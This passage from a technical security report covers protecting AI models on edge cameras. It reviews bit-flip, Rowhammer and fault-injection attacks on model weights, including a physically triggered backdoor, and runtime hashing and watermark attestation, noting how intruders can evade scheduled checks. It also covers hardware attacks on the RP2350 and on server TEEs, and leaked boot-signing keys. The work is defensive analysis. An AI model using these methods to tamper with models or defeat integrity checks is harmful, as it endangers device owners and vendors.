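| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 8-bit | 1 | 69% → 0% | Simulation |
| Lin and colleagues | ResNet-50, 16-bit | 1 | 80.26% → 0.02% | Workstation graphics processor |
| Abumandour and colleagues | MobileNetV1, 8-bit | 5.3 on average | 85.4% → 50.2% | Server |
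| Abumandour and colleagues | ResNet-50, 8-bit | 10.0 on average | 96.1% → 13.4% | Server |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 128.5 on average | 62.2% → 25.0% | Server |

None of these attacks ran on an edge device. Rowhammer has worked against other software on phones and embedded systems, so a camera's memory may be vulnerable too, depending on the memory chip.

The experiments on edge hardware relied on physical access. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), Breier, Kučerák and Hou aimed electromagnetic pulses at an embedded memory chip that held image classifiers. One pulse almost completely destroyed the accuracy of models with floating-point weights, while an 8-bit VGG-11 kept about 70%. *FATCAT* (2026) reports that one pulse during a robot's start-up can make it behave dangerously until someone shuts it down.

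Bits can also flip by accident. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) simulated random flips in three of every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model, OPT-125M. Most of the 500 trials did little harm, but 26 (5.2%) severely degraded the model.

An intruder on the camera seems more likely to overwrite the weights directly than to use Rowhammer, because overwriting them takes far less effort for anyone who controls the operating system. Rowhammer matters mainly when the intruder is confined to a process with few permissions.

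### Hardening the runtime

Ordinary security measures make it harder for an intruder to get from one program to another. Under the principle of least privilege, each process gets only the access it needs. The camera's detector can read the model, receive images and use the NPU, but it cannot open network connections or write to the model's directory. The web server has no access to the model, and only a small update program can install a new model.

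A sandbox further limits which operating system functions a process can use. Once the detector has loaded its model, it needs only a few of these functions, so the vendor can block the rest. An attacker who takes over the detector through a parser bug then cannot easily start other programs or send data out. But sandboxes do fail, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that researchers in numerous studies have bypassed the isolation around on-device models, both in software and in hardware.

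Writing the parser in a memory-safe language such as Rust would prevent the overflow described earlier, because the program would stop with an error when the copy reached the end of the reserved memory. But a malicious file could still crash the detector repeatedly, and the code that does the model's arithmetic is often in C or C++. Converting models to a very simple format before release also helps.

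Read-only storage stops ordinary processes from changing the model file. An intruder with full administrator rights may be able to make the storage writable again, so a hash tree is a useful addition. The vendor should also close the debug ports before sale, because someone with a cable could otherwise read or change memory regardless of the software's permissions. Even very cheap chips can support some of these protections. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a survey of AI on microcontrollers in which secure boot and the chips' built-in read and write locks are judged practical.

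These measures still leave the NPU driver exposed, because the detector has to use it. If the driver has a bug, an attacker inside the sandbox may be able to take over the operating system.

Least privilege does not prevent Rowhammer either, since any process that can access memory quickly enough may cause bit flips. But the attack by Abumandour and colleagues depends on running on the same processor core as the victim and on memory statistics that Linux normally shows to every process. Hiding the statistics and reserving a core for the detector would obstruct this version. Citadel, a more thorough defence, keeps different processes' data physically apart in memory and uses 7.2% more memory on average.

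### Checking the model while it runs

The most direct check is to hash the weights in memory at regular intervals and compare the result with a trusted value, as *FATCAT* recommends. If the hashes differ, the camera can reload the model from its signed file.

Hashing a small detector takes little time. The MobileNetV1 in the server tests has 211,000 parameters, or roughly 211 KB, which takes about 4 milliseconds to hash at 50 MB per second. A camera that analyses one frame per second could check the whole model before each frame using about 0.4% of its processor time. An 8 GB language model would take eight seconds to hash at 1 GB per second, so *FATCAT* suggests checking only the most safety-critical layers or running the check during idle time.

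If the device checks the model every minute, tampering can go undetected for up to a minute, which may be long enough for a burglary. An intruder who knows the schedule can also restore the original weights just before each check, so random timing is better. The checking code and the trusted hash need to be isolated from the operating system, ideally in a TEE, or the intruder can change them too. The check must also read the copy that the NPU uses, because a processor that hashes an older copy in its cache could miss a change in main memory.

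A hash of the weights does not cover everything that affects a model's output. *JITterFlip* (2026) describes using Rowhammer to flip a single bit in a language model's runtime instead of its weights. Language models also keep intermediate results from earlier text in a cache. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of that cache when the server stores it and again whenever the server reuses it. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it.

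Some faults disappear before any check can find them. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden trigger in a model that otherwise recognised handwritten digits with over 97% accuracy. They then used electromagnetic pulses to change one byte of an intermediate result on a common microcontroller. The pulses produced the right fault in about 6% to 34% of attempts, depending on the target, and each time they did, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. Hashing the weights and the input image would not reveal the attack, because neither changed.

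Error-correcting memory works continuously. It stores extra bits with each piece of data, typically enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that switching it on stopped their attack, but used 6.5% of the graphics processor's memory and slowed AI tasks by 3% to 10%. *FATCAT* notes that edge accelerators often lack this memory, and that a strong pulse can flip more bits together than it can handle. Error-correcting memory also doesn't protect against an intruder who overwrites the weights through software, because it calculates new check bits for the altered data.

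Checksums, short values calculated from a group of weights, need less computation than full hashes. Earlier attacks usually targeted certain bits, which RADAR protects, and certain layers, which HASHTAG checks. Abumandour and colleagues argue that their attack avoids both defences by targeting biases and other high-precision numbers. In their tests of two other kinds of defence, clipping extreme values between layers did not lower the attack's success rate, and answering from randomly chosen points in the network raised the median number of bit flips needed only from four to six.

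*SANAI* (2026) hides check bits, scrambled with a secret key, in the least significant bits of the weights, so it needs no extra storage. Its main design puts weights in groups of 16 and detects any single flip in the protected bits. The extra circuitry takes up about half a percent of the accelerator's area, according to design-tool estimates. Like RADAR and HASHTAG, SANAI covers only the weights, according to a comparison in *SILK* (2026). SILK extends such checks to intermediate results and the language model's cache.

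*Crossfire* (2025), a defence for graph neural networks, uses a four-byte hash for each layer, so a random change has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of going undetected. That is enough to protect against accidental bit flips, but an intruder who can choose the replacement weights could search for a set with the same hash unless the calculation includes a secret key.

| Check | How long tampering can go undetected |
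|---|---|
| Signature at start-up only | Until the next restart or reload |
| Hash of all weights every minute | Up to a minute, or indefinitely if the intruder keeps restoring the weights in time |
| Error-correcting memory | Until the device next reads the data, or indefinitely for changes made through software |
| Checksums on selected layers | Until the next check, or indefinitely in other layers |

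### Checking a language model by its watermark

*AttestLLM* checks a random sample of a language model's layers for a watermark instead of hashing the whole model. The method is meant to stop people in the supply chain, such as resellers, from replacing the vendor's model with an unauthorised one.

Before sale, the vendor assigns each layer part of a secret signature, averaging 20 bits per layer. It then adjusts the layer's weights slightly so that, for certain secret inputs, multiplying the layer's output by a secret matrix produces those bits. The vendor embeds this watermark both before and after compressing the weights, because compression weakens it.

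On the device, the model runs outside the TEE, while the checker runs in a protected virtual machine with 512 MB of memory. By default, a check follows every 100 tokens of output:

1. The checker chooses some layers at random, for example four of the 36 in Qwen3-8B.
2. The device copies those layers into the protected virtual machine.
3. The checker runs each layer on the secret inputs and decodes its signature.
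4. If any bit is wrong, the checker blocks the model and resets the device.

A timer stops the model if the layers do not arrive in time. Between checks, the hypervisor watches for changes to the model's memory.

In tests with six language models on an Arm-based device, the checks added an average of 8.3% to the time per token for 8-bit models and 9.3% for 4-bit ones. Energy use rose by about 7%. Running 8-bit models piece by piece inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) added 626% to the time. Every layer of the watermarked models passed the checks, and no layer of the unmarked models did. Retraining four of the 32 layers in Llama3-8B made those four fail.

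The checker still has to sample an altered layer to detect it. If an attacker changes t of N layers and the checker samples k, the probability that r rounds all miss the change is

(C(N − t, k) / C(N, k))^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four altered layers in Qwen3-8B, one round misses them 61% of the time, but ten rounds, covering 1,000 tokens, miss them only 0.7% of the time. A single bit flip alters just one layer. One round then misses it 89% of the time and ten rounds miss it 31% of the time. On average it would take nine rounds, or 900 tokens, to sample that layer.

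Sampling the layer may not detect a single flipped bit. Retraining changes many weights, but one flipped bit could ruin the model's answers to ordinary questions and still leave the layer's signature intact on the secret inputs. The *AttestLLM* experiments did not include bit flips. The hypervisor's monitoring may also fail to detect them, because Rowhammer changes memory without any program writing to the affected page.

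*AttestLLM* also assumes that the operating system is trustworthy and correctly reports which memory the model is using. This assumption is reasonable if a reseller has only swapped the model, but not if an intruder has taken over the operating system.

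## Whether a hardware root of trust holds against someone who has the device

Checks at start-up and checks on a running model both depend on some part of the camera that an intruder cannot change. A boot ROM and a key hash stored in fuses work well against an intruder on the network. But someone who has the camera can attack the chip itself by disturbing it, measuring it or tapping the wires around it. Researchers have broken the security of processors this way with equipment costing from less than €50 to about $250,000, and what they gained also varied widely.

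### A one-dollar chip and a $20,000 prize

The RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024, costs about a dollar. It can start only signed software if the buyer enables this, and it keeps keys in write-once memory, its equivalent of the camera's fuses. It also has detectors for glitches, brief disturbances that make a processor skip an instruction or corrupt data.

Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes the company's offer of $10,000 to the first person to read a 128-bit secret from a locked chip. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. Four entrants then succeeded, each by a different method, and all received the full prize. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth method. The cost estimates below come from Keysight's *Security Highlight: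 RP2350 Hardware Attacks* (2025), an article by specialists who help chip designers resist such attacks.

| Attack | Access and equipment | Result | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch in the restart code | USB and power connections, fairly cheap equipment | Unsigned software runs | Buyers can switch the function off for good; fixed in the next revision |
| Power cut to the write-once memory | One power pin, well under $1,000 | Debugging reopens and exposes the secret | No workaround; fixed in the next revision |
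| Laser pulse before the signature check | Back of the package ground away, home-built laser for under €1,000 | Unsigned software runs | No workaround; fixed in the next revision |
| Two electromagnetic pulses | Small coil on top of the chip | Locked memory becomes readable | Buyers can disable the USB bootloader; fixed in the next revision |
| Imaging with an ion beam | Machine and operator at $400–600 an hour, for several days per chip | Secret bits, blurred together in pairs | Not fixed; advice on how to store secrets |

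These figures leave out most of the labour. Marius Muench, who found the voltage glitch, described the work as "a multi-month project" with many dead ends. Others can skip much of that work once the method is public.

Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Security through Transparency* that the attacks worked despite countermeasures designed to stop them. The chip is simpler than a camera processor that runs Linux, but it is the kind found in small AI sensors, and both types of processor start from a boot ROM. There is little reason to think the chip is unusually weak. When it launched the chip, Raspberry Pi said that broad-market microcontrollers often lack effective protection against faults. That claim was partly marketing, but few competitors have offered the public a prize for disproving their own security claims.

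### Mistakes that stay in the silicon

Three of the five attacks exploited weaknesses in the boot ROM. Muench's attack used a ROM function that restarts the chip and continues from any chosen address. Only software that had already passed the signature check was supposed to use this function. The code that received restart requests had protection against faults, but the function that carried them out was written on the assumption that its input was safe. Skipping one instruction was enough to make the chip run unsigned code.

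Raspberry Pi could not correct the ROM in chips it had already sold. In July 2025, it announced a revised chip, the A4, with new boot code built into its wiring layers (*RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*).

Attackers can exploit some boot ROM flaws without glitching the chip. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, cites checkm8, a flaw in older iPhones, and several flaws in MediaTek's phone chips. The manufacturers fixed these in newer chips. These attacks need little more than a cable and a program, so they spread far more easily than attacks that need a laser.

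Other start-up logic can fail in the same way. Each time an FPGA starts, it loads a file that configures its circuits, and many FPGAs protect that file with encryption and authentication. Starbleed, an attack published in 2020, broke both protections on two families of Xilinx chips. According to Oesch and colleagues, it required only access to the configuration interface. They caution that the flaw does not necessarily extend to other families, so buyers have to assess each family separately.

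### Faults that skip or corrupt a check

Attackers can sometimes cause physical faults through software. CLKSCREW (2017) broke TrustZone and Plundervolt (2019) broke SGX, Intel's TEE, by abusing processors' power-saving controls to cause errors. Both are old results on specific chips, but Oesch and colleagues cite them as a reason not to assume that a TEE resists someone who has captured the device.

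An attacker who has the device can disturb its power supply directly. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes such an attack on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a processor from its Jetson line of edge AI boards. A voltage glitch enabled a hidden bootloader with the highest privileges. The researchers extracted the bootloader's code and the decryption keys for later start-up stages. They could also have used the attack to run unapproved software. NVIDIA confirmed the flaw and said future generations would include countermeasures.

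Countermeasures can create new weaknesses. When the RP2350 starts, it reads its security settings from write-once memory. To detect power faults, it also reads a known test value and rejects the settings if that value comes back wrong. Aedan Cullen found that if the memory lost power just after the test, it kept returning the test value in place of the settings, and the chip read that value as settings that allowed debugging.

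The RP2350's glitch detectors also worked less well than Raspberry Pi had hoped. Hextree found that even at their highest sensitivity, the detectors missed enough voltage glitches to make attacks feasible. Electromagnetic pulses affect such a small area that they did not disturb the detectors. IOActive, which carried out the ion-beam attack, notes that the chip has only four detectors and that a focused laser should bypass them. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults reliably, and how much a laser attack costs.

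The revised A4 has also been broken, though by a much more expensive attack. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) targeted the setting that permanently disables debugging. The chip stores eight copies of this setting and applies it if at least three are intact, so damaging one copy does not re-enable debugging. However, trusted software can turn debugging back on through a register, a tiny working memory inside the chip, which overrides the setting and has no backup copies. Laser pulses changed two of the register's bits, which reopened the debug port with full access to the Secure World.

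Even then, the secret was unreadable after a normal start, because the device's software had locked it. Plin got past that lock with a recovery restart, which stops the chip before that software runs. The stored settings still allowed the Secure World to read the secret, and the debug port now had the same rights. A stricter permanent lock would not suit a key that the device needs every time it starts.

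Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) also reports that the laboratory equipment cost about $250,000. Finding where to aim the laser took most of the effort. Plin first photographed the faint infrared light that transistors emit when they switch, in five sessions of about 11 hours each. This narrowed the laser search to 82 square micrometres, about 0.006% of the chip's logic area. After calibration, reopening the port took as little as five seconds.

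The five-second figure comes from one chip, and Plin calibrated the laser on that chip before locking it. A real attacker would have to calibrate on an unlocked chip and then use the same laser positions on a locked one. This is plausible because chips of the same revision share a layout, but Plin did not test it.

Plin told Raspberry Pi about the attack in July 2026, a year after the A4 came out. Software cannot fully prevent it, because software can monitor the register only while it is running. Plin recommends extending the redundancy from the stored setting to the register that can override it.

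### Keys and weights that leak through measurement

Raspberry Pi's second challenge went better for the defenders. Its target is the code that decrypts software from the external flash chip as the RP2350 starts. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) explains that attackers typically record hundreds of thousands or millions of measurements of a chip's power use or emissions while it decrypts data. If this reveals only part of the key, they can try every possibility for the rest.

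The decryption code in Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* combined masking with a shuffled order of operations. After almost six months, nobody had claimed the $20,000 prize, so Raspberry Pi removed the shuffling to make the target easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The company's own team could distinguish a key of all zeros from one of all ones, but could not use this to narrow down a normal key much. The lack of a winner is encouraging, but $20,000 is a small reward for this kind of work, and anyone who could sell the result for more had no reason to enter.

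This protects the key during decryption, but the decrypted model still has to travel between memory and the processor. *HOMARD* (2026) reports that power sensors built into modern Arm chips pick up this traffic. Software without special privileges could use their readings to recover either the value of a byte coming from main memory or the number of ones in a block of data. Even the number of ones narrows down what the data could be, since only 28 of a byte's 256 possible values contain exactly two ones.

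*HOMARD* recommends using the chip's software to block access to these sensors, but this does not stop someone with a probe on the circuit board or an administrator who controls the operating system.

Keys can also leave traces in a chip's memory, because memory cells change slightly when they hold the same data for a long time. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), a paper on smart homes, describes UntrustZone, an earlier study in which researchers sped up this ageing and extracted AES encryption keys from 13 devices despite TrustZone. The attack took less than 24 hours per device, which is shorter than many guests' stays in a rented home.

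### Memory and wires outside the chip

The camera's flash storage and main memory are separate parts, connected to the processor by metal tracks on the circuit board. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* warns manufacturers not to trust code in flash memory if an attacker has physical access. Verified boot deals with altered code, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using inexpensive tools to record the traffic between the flash chip and the processor. Main memory also keeps its contents for a short time after the power goes off, and researchers have used this to recover secrets from computers and phones.

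The separate flash chip is a risk for rollback protection too. *Hello Again* (2026) examines Intel and AMD PCs whose flash chips contain counters that should only go up. The researchers inserted an interposer, a small circuit board that can read or change the signals passing through it. They found weaknesses in flash chips and in how the two companies use them, and the AMD flaw was exploitable even when the flash chip itself had no flaw. The attack let them guess Windows Hello PINs by brute force. Building the interposer took considerable skill, but a camera that keeps its version counter in external flash also needs to protect a similar connection.

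Interposers have done the most damage on servers, where TEEs are supposed to protect customers' data from the company that runs the machines. The processor encrypts everything it sends to main memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tapped the connection between the processor and memory on recent Intel and AMD servers. They built their equipment for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron, although an earlier estimate had put the cost at around $170,000.

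The attack was possible because, until the encryption key changes, identical data at the same memory address always produce the same encrypted value. The attacker can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. During some signing calculations, the processor repeatedly reads an entry from a small table, and pieces of the secret signing key determine which entry. If the table has 16 entries, recognising one reveals four bits of the signing key, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit key.

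Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel server's attestation key, which let them sign false evidence that software was running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check for AI workloads while running those workloads without TEE protection.

Battering RAM, a related attack from 2025, used a cheaper interposer to make several memory addresses point to the same physical location. KU Leuven, one of the universities involved, puts the cost at less than €50. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel's older TEE for consumer PCs resisted this class of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Server chips omit that protection so they can encrypt much more memory, up to 1 TB instead of 512 MB.

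Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption hardware with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its server TEE. Keysight's *Security Highlight: DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) points out that such attacks were excluded from the start. The companies therefore broke no promise, but some customers had relied on the technology where they did not trust the operator.

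### How far the server attacks apply to a camera

These exact attacks do not work on cameras, because they target particular Intel and AMD designs and both interposers fit into a server's memory slots. A camera's memory is usually soldered to the board, which makes it harder to insert a circuit between memory and processor. Some processors are even mounted directly underneath their memory.

Chuang and colleagues also modified the server's operating system to control where data went and when the processor used it. A server's operator can do this freely. On the camera, verified boot would reject a modified Linux, so an attacker would first have to bypass that check or exploit a bug in the running system.

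In other respects, the camera is worse off, because TrustZone restricts which software can reach a region of memory but does not itself encrypt the contents. On a chip with no separate memory encryption, anyone who can tap the memory connection can read the weights directly, without the table trick. Arm's newer CCA does encrypt protected memory, but buyers would still need to know whether identical data always produce the same encrypted value.

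Cloud services have responded to *TEE.fail* by verifying that a server is in a secure building, or by accepting only processors known to be in one. Neither check can protect a product designed to be installed somewhere unsecured, such as a porch.

Keeping data inside the chip's package is more practical for small devices. For 20 cents more, Raspberry Pi sells a version of the RP2350 with 2 MB of flash in the package, which removes the exposed flash connection. The standard version can decrypt its software into memory on the chip, and a very small model could run from there too, but a detector that needs tens of megabytes of working memory would not fit.

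### Tamper-resistant chips and certificates

Chip makers offer dedicated parts for customers who need physical protection. A secure element is a small chip designed to hold keys and resist tampering, like the one in a bank card. Attackers have broken some of these too. Hériveaux (2022), in *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*, recounts the history of one family made by Microchip:

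- In 2020, Ledger's laboratory reported an attack on the ATECC508A that needed one laser fault.
- In 2021, it reported an attack on the ATECC608A that needed two.
- Microchip then released the ATECC608B with new countermeasures, and Hériveaux found three more vulnerabilities in other commands.

All these revisions changed only the ROM and kept the same silicon, but the underlying weakness was in the chip's data storage. Abdellatif and Hériveaux, in *DeepCover DS28C36*, also used double laser faults against a chip from another maker that is common in secure boot for IoT devices. Ledger has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells devices that rely on secure chips, but others can check the technical results of its attacks.

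Secure elements still raise the skill and equipment an attack requires, and a buyer can ask for evidence of by how much. Common Criteria, the main international framework for security evaluation, rates an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. For smartcards and similar chips, evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. The framework has five levels of vulnerability testing, and the highest assumes a very capable attacker. EUCC, the EU certification scheme based on Common Criteria, labels levels one and two "substantial" and levels three to five "high".

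A certificate covers a specific version of a product and the attacks that evaluators knew about and tried. It therefore becomes less informative with age, particularly when attack equipment gets cheaper as quickly as lasers and interposers have. The vendor also has to check what the certificate covers. If a certified secure element releases the model's key to an ordinary processor, the certificate does not cover the key after its release or the decrypted weights in main memory.

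In its article on the RP2350, Keysight argues that a few well-intentioned countermeasures are only a beginning, and that designers should test every layer both in simulation and on real chips. Simulations often reveal about 20 places in 20 lines of code where a fault could help an attacker. Raspberry Pi concedes that anything is breakable with enough time and resources. That seems right, so a buyer should compare the time and resources an attack would take with what the attacker would gain.

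### The cost of one camera and of a fleet

The cost of an attack has two parts. Let F be the cost of developing the attack and buying equipment, and c the cost of repeating it on each camera. If every camera has its own secret, exposing n cameras costs

F + nc

If they all share one secret, the cost is F + c, however many there are.

Suppose F is $250,000, the price of the laser equipment, and opening each chip costs $500. If the cameras share a secret, exposing 100,000 of them costs $250,500, or about $2.50 each. If each camera has its own secret, exposing them all costs $50.25 million, or about $500 each, and the attacker must obtain all 100,000 cameras.

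The high cost of attack equipment is therefore poor protection for a shared secret. It protects a single camera's secret quite well, since few people would spend $250,000 to spy through one camera. But Keysight suggests that someone could build the RP2350 voltage glitches into a modchip, an add-on circuit that typically costs less than $100. At that price, separate keys would still protect the rest of the fleet, but a moderately skilled attacker could compromise an individual camera.

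The consequences also depend on what the chip holds. The camera needs only the hash of a public key to verify software, and a thief cannot use that hash to sign software. A fault that skips the signature check affects only the camera under attack, and every other camera continues to reject unsigned software. To make the others accept malicious software, an attacker would need the vendor's private key, which is never stored in the camera.

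Secrecy is harder to protect than integrity. If every camera shares the same detector, a thief who decrypts it on one camera has the model, even if each camera has its own key. The model's secrecy therefore depends on the least secure camera a thief can buy, whereas the integrity of the other cameras can survive the failure of one camera's hardware root of trust.

Attacks on single cameras can still hurt someone other than the attacker. Someone selling a used camera could install spying software before posting it, and a landlord could do the same before a tenant moves in. Attacks that destroy the chip's package are of little use because the camera must still work and look normal afterwards. A voltage glitch that leaves no visible damage is a more realistic danger. If the altered software does not survive a restart, the attacker would also need to leave a modchip inside.

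### Repairing a device whose first code cannot change

The boot ROM is trustworthy because nobody can alter it, but this also means its maker cannot repair it. If it were updatable, another component would have to check the updates, and that component would become the new first stage, with the same problem.

Designers can reduce the risk by making the ROM do as little as possible and leaving complicated work, such as USB updates, to later code that the vendor can replace. They can also include write-once switches that turn off individual functions. Such switches could block two of the RP2350's three ROM flaws, so a manufacturer could protect devices it had already sold, although one of the fixes also removed the ability to update the device over USB. No switch could block the laser attack on the signature check, because a chip cannot turn off the check that its security depends on.

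The way a secret is stored can sometimes compensate for a hardware weakness. The ion-beam attack on the RP2350 reveals whether at least one of two neighbouring bits is 1, but not which. Raspberry Pi recommends storing each secret bit as a pair, either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, because both pairs look the same to the attacker. In case someone learns to separate the bits, the company also suggests storing a larger block of data and hashing it to obtain the key. A vendor could store secrets this way at the factory, but may not be able to rearrange them in cameras it has already sold.

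The CRA requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period, which is normally at least five years. The RP2350 is just over two years old, and researchers have already published attacks on both its original version and the A4. A camera vendor should therefore expect to learn of a flaw in its processor during the support period.

If the chip has a suitable switch, the vendor can send out an update that sets it. The change is permanent and a mistake could disable every camera, so it would be wise to test the update on a few units first. Without a switch, the vendor can still limit the damage by replacing shared credentials, no longer storing secrets the camera does not need, using a repaired chip in new cameras and telling owners what risks remain. It could also withhold new AI models from cameras with the old chip, but that would punish customers for a fault they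 did not cause.

None of these measures repairs the ROM. The Act expects vendors to deal with vulnerabilities in proportion to the risk, and an update is one way to do this. For a laser attack that destroys the chip's package, an explanation and a new chip in later production may be enough. It would be much harder to justify leaving a flaw that anyone with a cable can exploit. If the flaw meant the camera no longer met the essential requirements, the vendor would have to take corrective action, which can include a recall.

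Old chips can stay on sale after a repaired version is released. Raspberry Pi stopped making the original RP2350 and withdrew its remaining stock from distributors, but a customer commenting on the announcement reported that one reseller planned to sell its older boards first. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer may not sell a camera with a known exploitable vulnerability if the manufacturer's risk assessment makes that requirement relevant. A manufacturer might argue that a flaw is not exploitable in practice if an attack on a private home would take a $250,000 laser. That would be hard to argue for a glitch that needs less than $1,000 of equipment, especially when a repaired chip is available at the same price.

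## Who decides what the device may run

A chain of trust enforces the choices of whoever holds the signing keys, which for most cameras is the manufacturer. The camera's boot ROM will start spyware if the manufacturer has signed it, but will reject a bug fix that the owner wrote.

### Why manufacturers lock their cameras

Camera makers mostly cite tampering as the reason for secure boot. Techzine reports an example from Axis, a network camera maker, in which someone robs a truck carrying 300 cameras to a Dutch distributor and installs a different operating system on them. With secure boot, the altered cameras will not start. Axis (2026) adds that secure boot guarantees that a camera runs the correct operating system even after a factory reset, but notes that it does not protect the configuration. On a camera like the Wyze models, the configuration would include the alert threshold.

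Google's *Nest's commitments to privacy and security* presents verified boot as a way to keep strangers out of the owner's account and devices. Verkada describes it as the defence that still works when all the others have failed. That description is fair for altered firmware, but verified boot wouldn't stop someone who logs in with a stolen password.

The argument for locked boot is stronger when an altered device could hurt other people. A driver who replaces a car's pedestrian detector puts pedestrians at risk without their consent. Locked boot also protects the vendor's investment, because an owner who could start a modified Linux could copy any model that runs outside a TEE.

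### Why others want owners to hold the keys

In *Free Software Foundation recommendations for free operating system distributions considering Secure Boot*, Sullivan (2012) uses the term "Restricted Boot" for a lock that the owner cannot remove. Manufacturers say they are protecting users from malicious software. Sullivan replies that users need protection from the manufacturers, and that computers "should always run only software approved by us [users]". Sullivan accepts that owners may let a company make those decisions, but says they must be able to take them back.

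Sullivan does not object to signature checks themselves. An owner who distrusts Microsoft can delete its key from a PC, add another and use Secure Boot to stop Windows from starting. Microsoft's Windows 8 rules required makers of ordinary PCs to let owners change the keys and turn the check off. The same rules prohibited makers from allowing either on devices with Arm processors, such as tablets. Most home cameras today are closer to those tablets than to PCs in how little control they give owners.

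Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a common free-software licence, supports Sullivan's position. A manufacturer that ships software under it must let users install modified versions, which means letting them disable or change the boot restrictions. A camera maker can avoid this duty by leaving out software under version 3, and can still use the Linux kernel, which is under version 2.

Right-to-repair campaigners object that once the vendor stops issuing updates, a locked camera cannot accept fixes from anyone else. Its owner then has to live with known flaws or throw away working hardware.

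The truck robbery is the hardest case for owner control. A camera can detect that someone is holding down a button, but not whether that person is the owner or a thief. A clear warning whenever an unlocked camera starts would at least alert the next buyer.

### Leaked keys and test keys

Both sides rely on key holders to protect their keys, and manufacturers have often failed to. Anyone who has the private half of UEFI Secure Boot's master key, the Platform Key, can change the lists of software that a computer accepts and rejects. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies start-up firmware to computer makers, provided test keys with labels such as "DO NOT TRUST" and expected its customers to replace them.

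Many manufacturers shipped devices without replacing the test keys. *PKfail* (2024), a report by the firmware security company Binarly, lists almost 900 affected device models and 22 different test keys. More than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection contained a test key, and these images were released between May 2012 and June 2024.

One of the private keys also became public. A GitHub repository published in January 2023 contained it in an encrypted file with a four-character password, and stayed online until June. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) counts 364 products that used this key, from manufacturers including Dell, Lenovo and Intel.

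Binarly also let people upload firmware for checking. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that 791 of the 10,095 images uploaded by September 2024 (7.8%) contained an untrusted key. Affected products included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. By October 2025 the count was 1,380 of 13,125 (10.5%). People who suspected a problem were probably more likely to upload their firmware, so these percentages may not represent the whole market.

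A Platform Key can be replaced. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, recommends using the manufacturer's firmware update or a key-replacement tool from Microsoft and its partners. Matrosov and Pagani found almost no affected firmware in 2025, so manufacturers seem to have stopped making the mistake. The researchers counted firmware images and product models, not machines in use, so the number of older computers that received the fix is unknown.

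Keys anchored in fuses are a worse problem. Intel's Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware against a key hash that the manufacturer burned into the hardware, much as the camera does. In 2023 a ransomware group stole data from the computer maker MSI, including four Boot Guard private keys that affected 116 MSI devices, according to Binarly (2025). Clevo, another computer maker, distributed a firmware update package that contained two Boot Guard private keys. Binarly found those keys in use in 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices.

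Clevo reportedly withdrew the package, but CERT/CC knew of no public steps to repair the affected devices. A new signing key would not help, because the fuses still accept the old one. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) notes that some of these devices had received updates only a few months earlier.

An attacker does not always need to steal the key. Matrosov and Pagani report that Google researchers found AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication in several generations of processors. With that key, the researchers could create updates to the processors' low-level instructions that the chips accepted as genuine.

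A camera vendor that starts from a chip maker's development kit could make the same mistake with a sample key that AMI's customers made. Comparing the key's hash with the hashes of known sample keys before burning the fuses would catch the mistake with little effort.

### Slow revocation

A key holder can also fail by not revoking its approval of vulnerable software. Many Linux systems start on Secure Boot PCs through a shim, a small program that Microsoft signs. Sullivan objected in 2012 that this made Linux users depend on Microsoft. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (July 2026) described 11 vulnerable shims with valid Microsoft signatures. An attacker could install one on an otherwise up-to-date computer and use its old flaws to bypass Secure Boot.

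PCWPlus' *Több mint egy évtizeden át kijátszható volt a Secure Boot* reports that Microsoft stopped trusting the shims only in June 2026, although some dated from 2013. The certificate behind their signatures had already expired, according to SC Media's *Old Microsoft-signed UEFI applications can bypass Secure Boot* (2026), but the shims still worked and had to be revoked explicitly.

Even a published revocation may not reach every device. In July 2024 Microsoft added a set of vulnerable programs to its block list, but the UEFI Forum's list, which other suppliers relied on, did not include them. Matrosov and Pagani report that devices outside Microsoft's update system lacked protection against a publicly known bypass for about six months.

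ETSI notes that many embedded systems have room for only a few revocations. A vendor that replaces its keys too often could run out of revocations before the camera reaches the end of its life.

### Making a signing key harder to misuse

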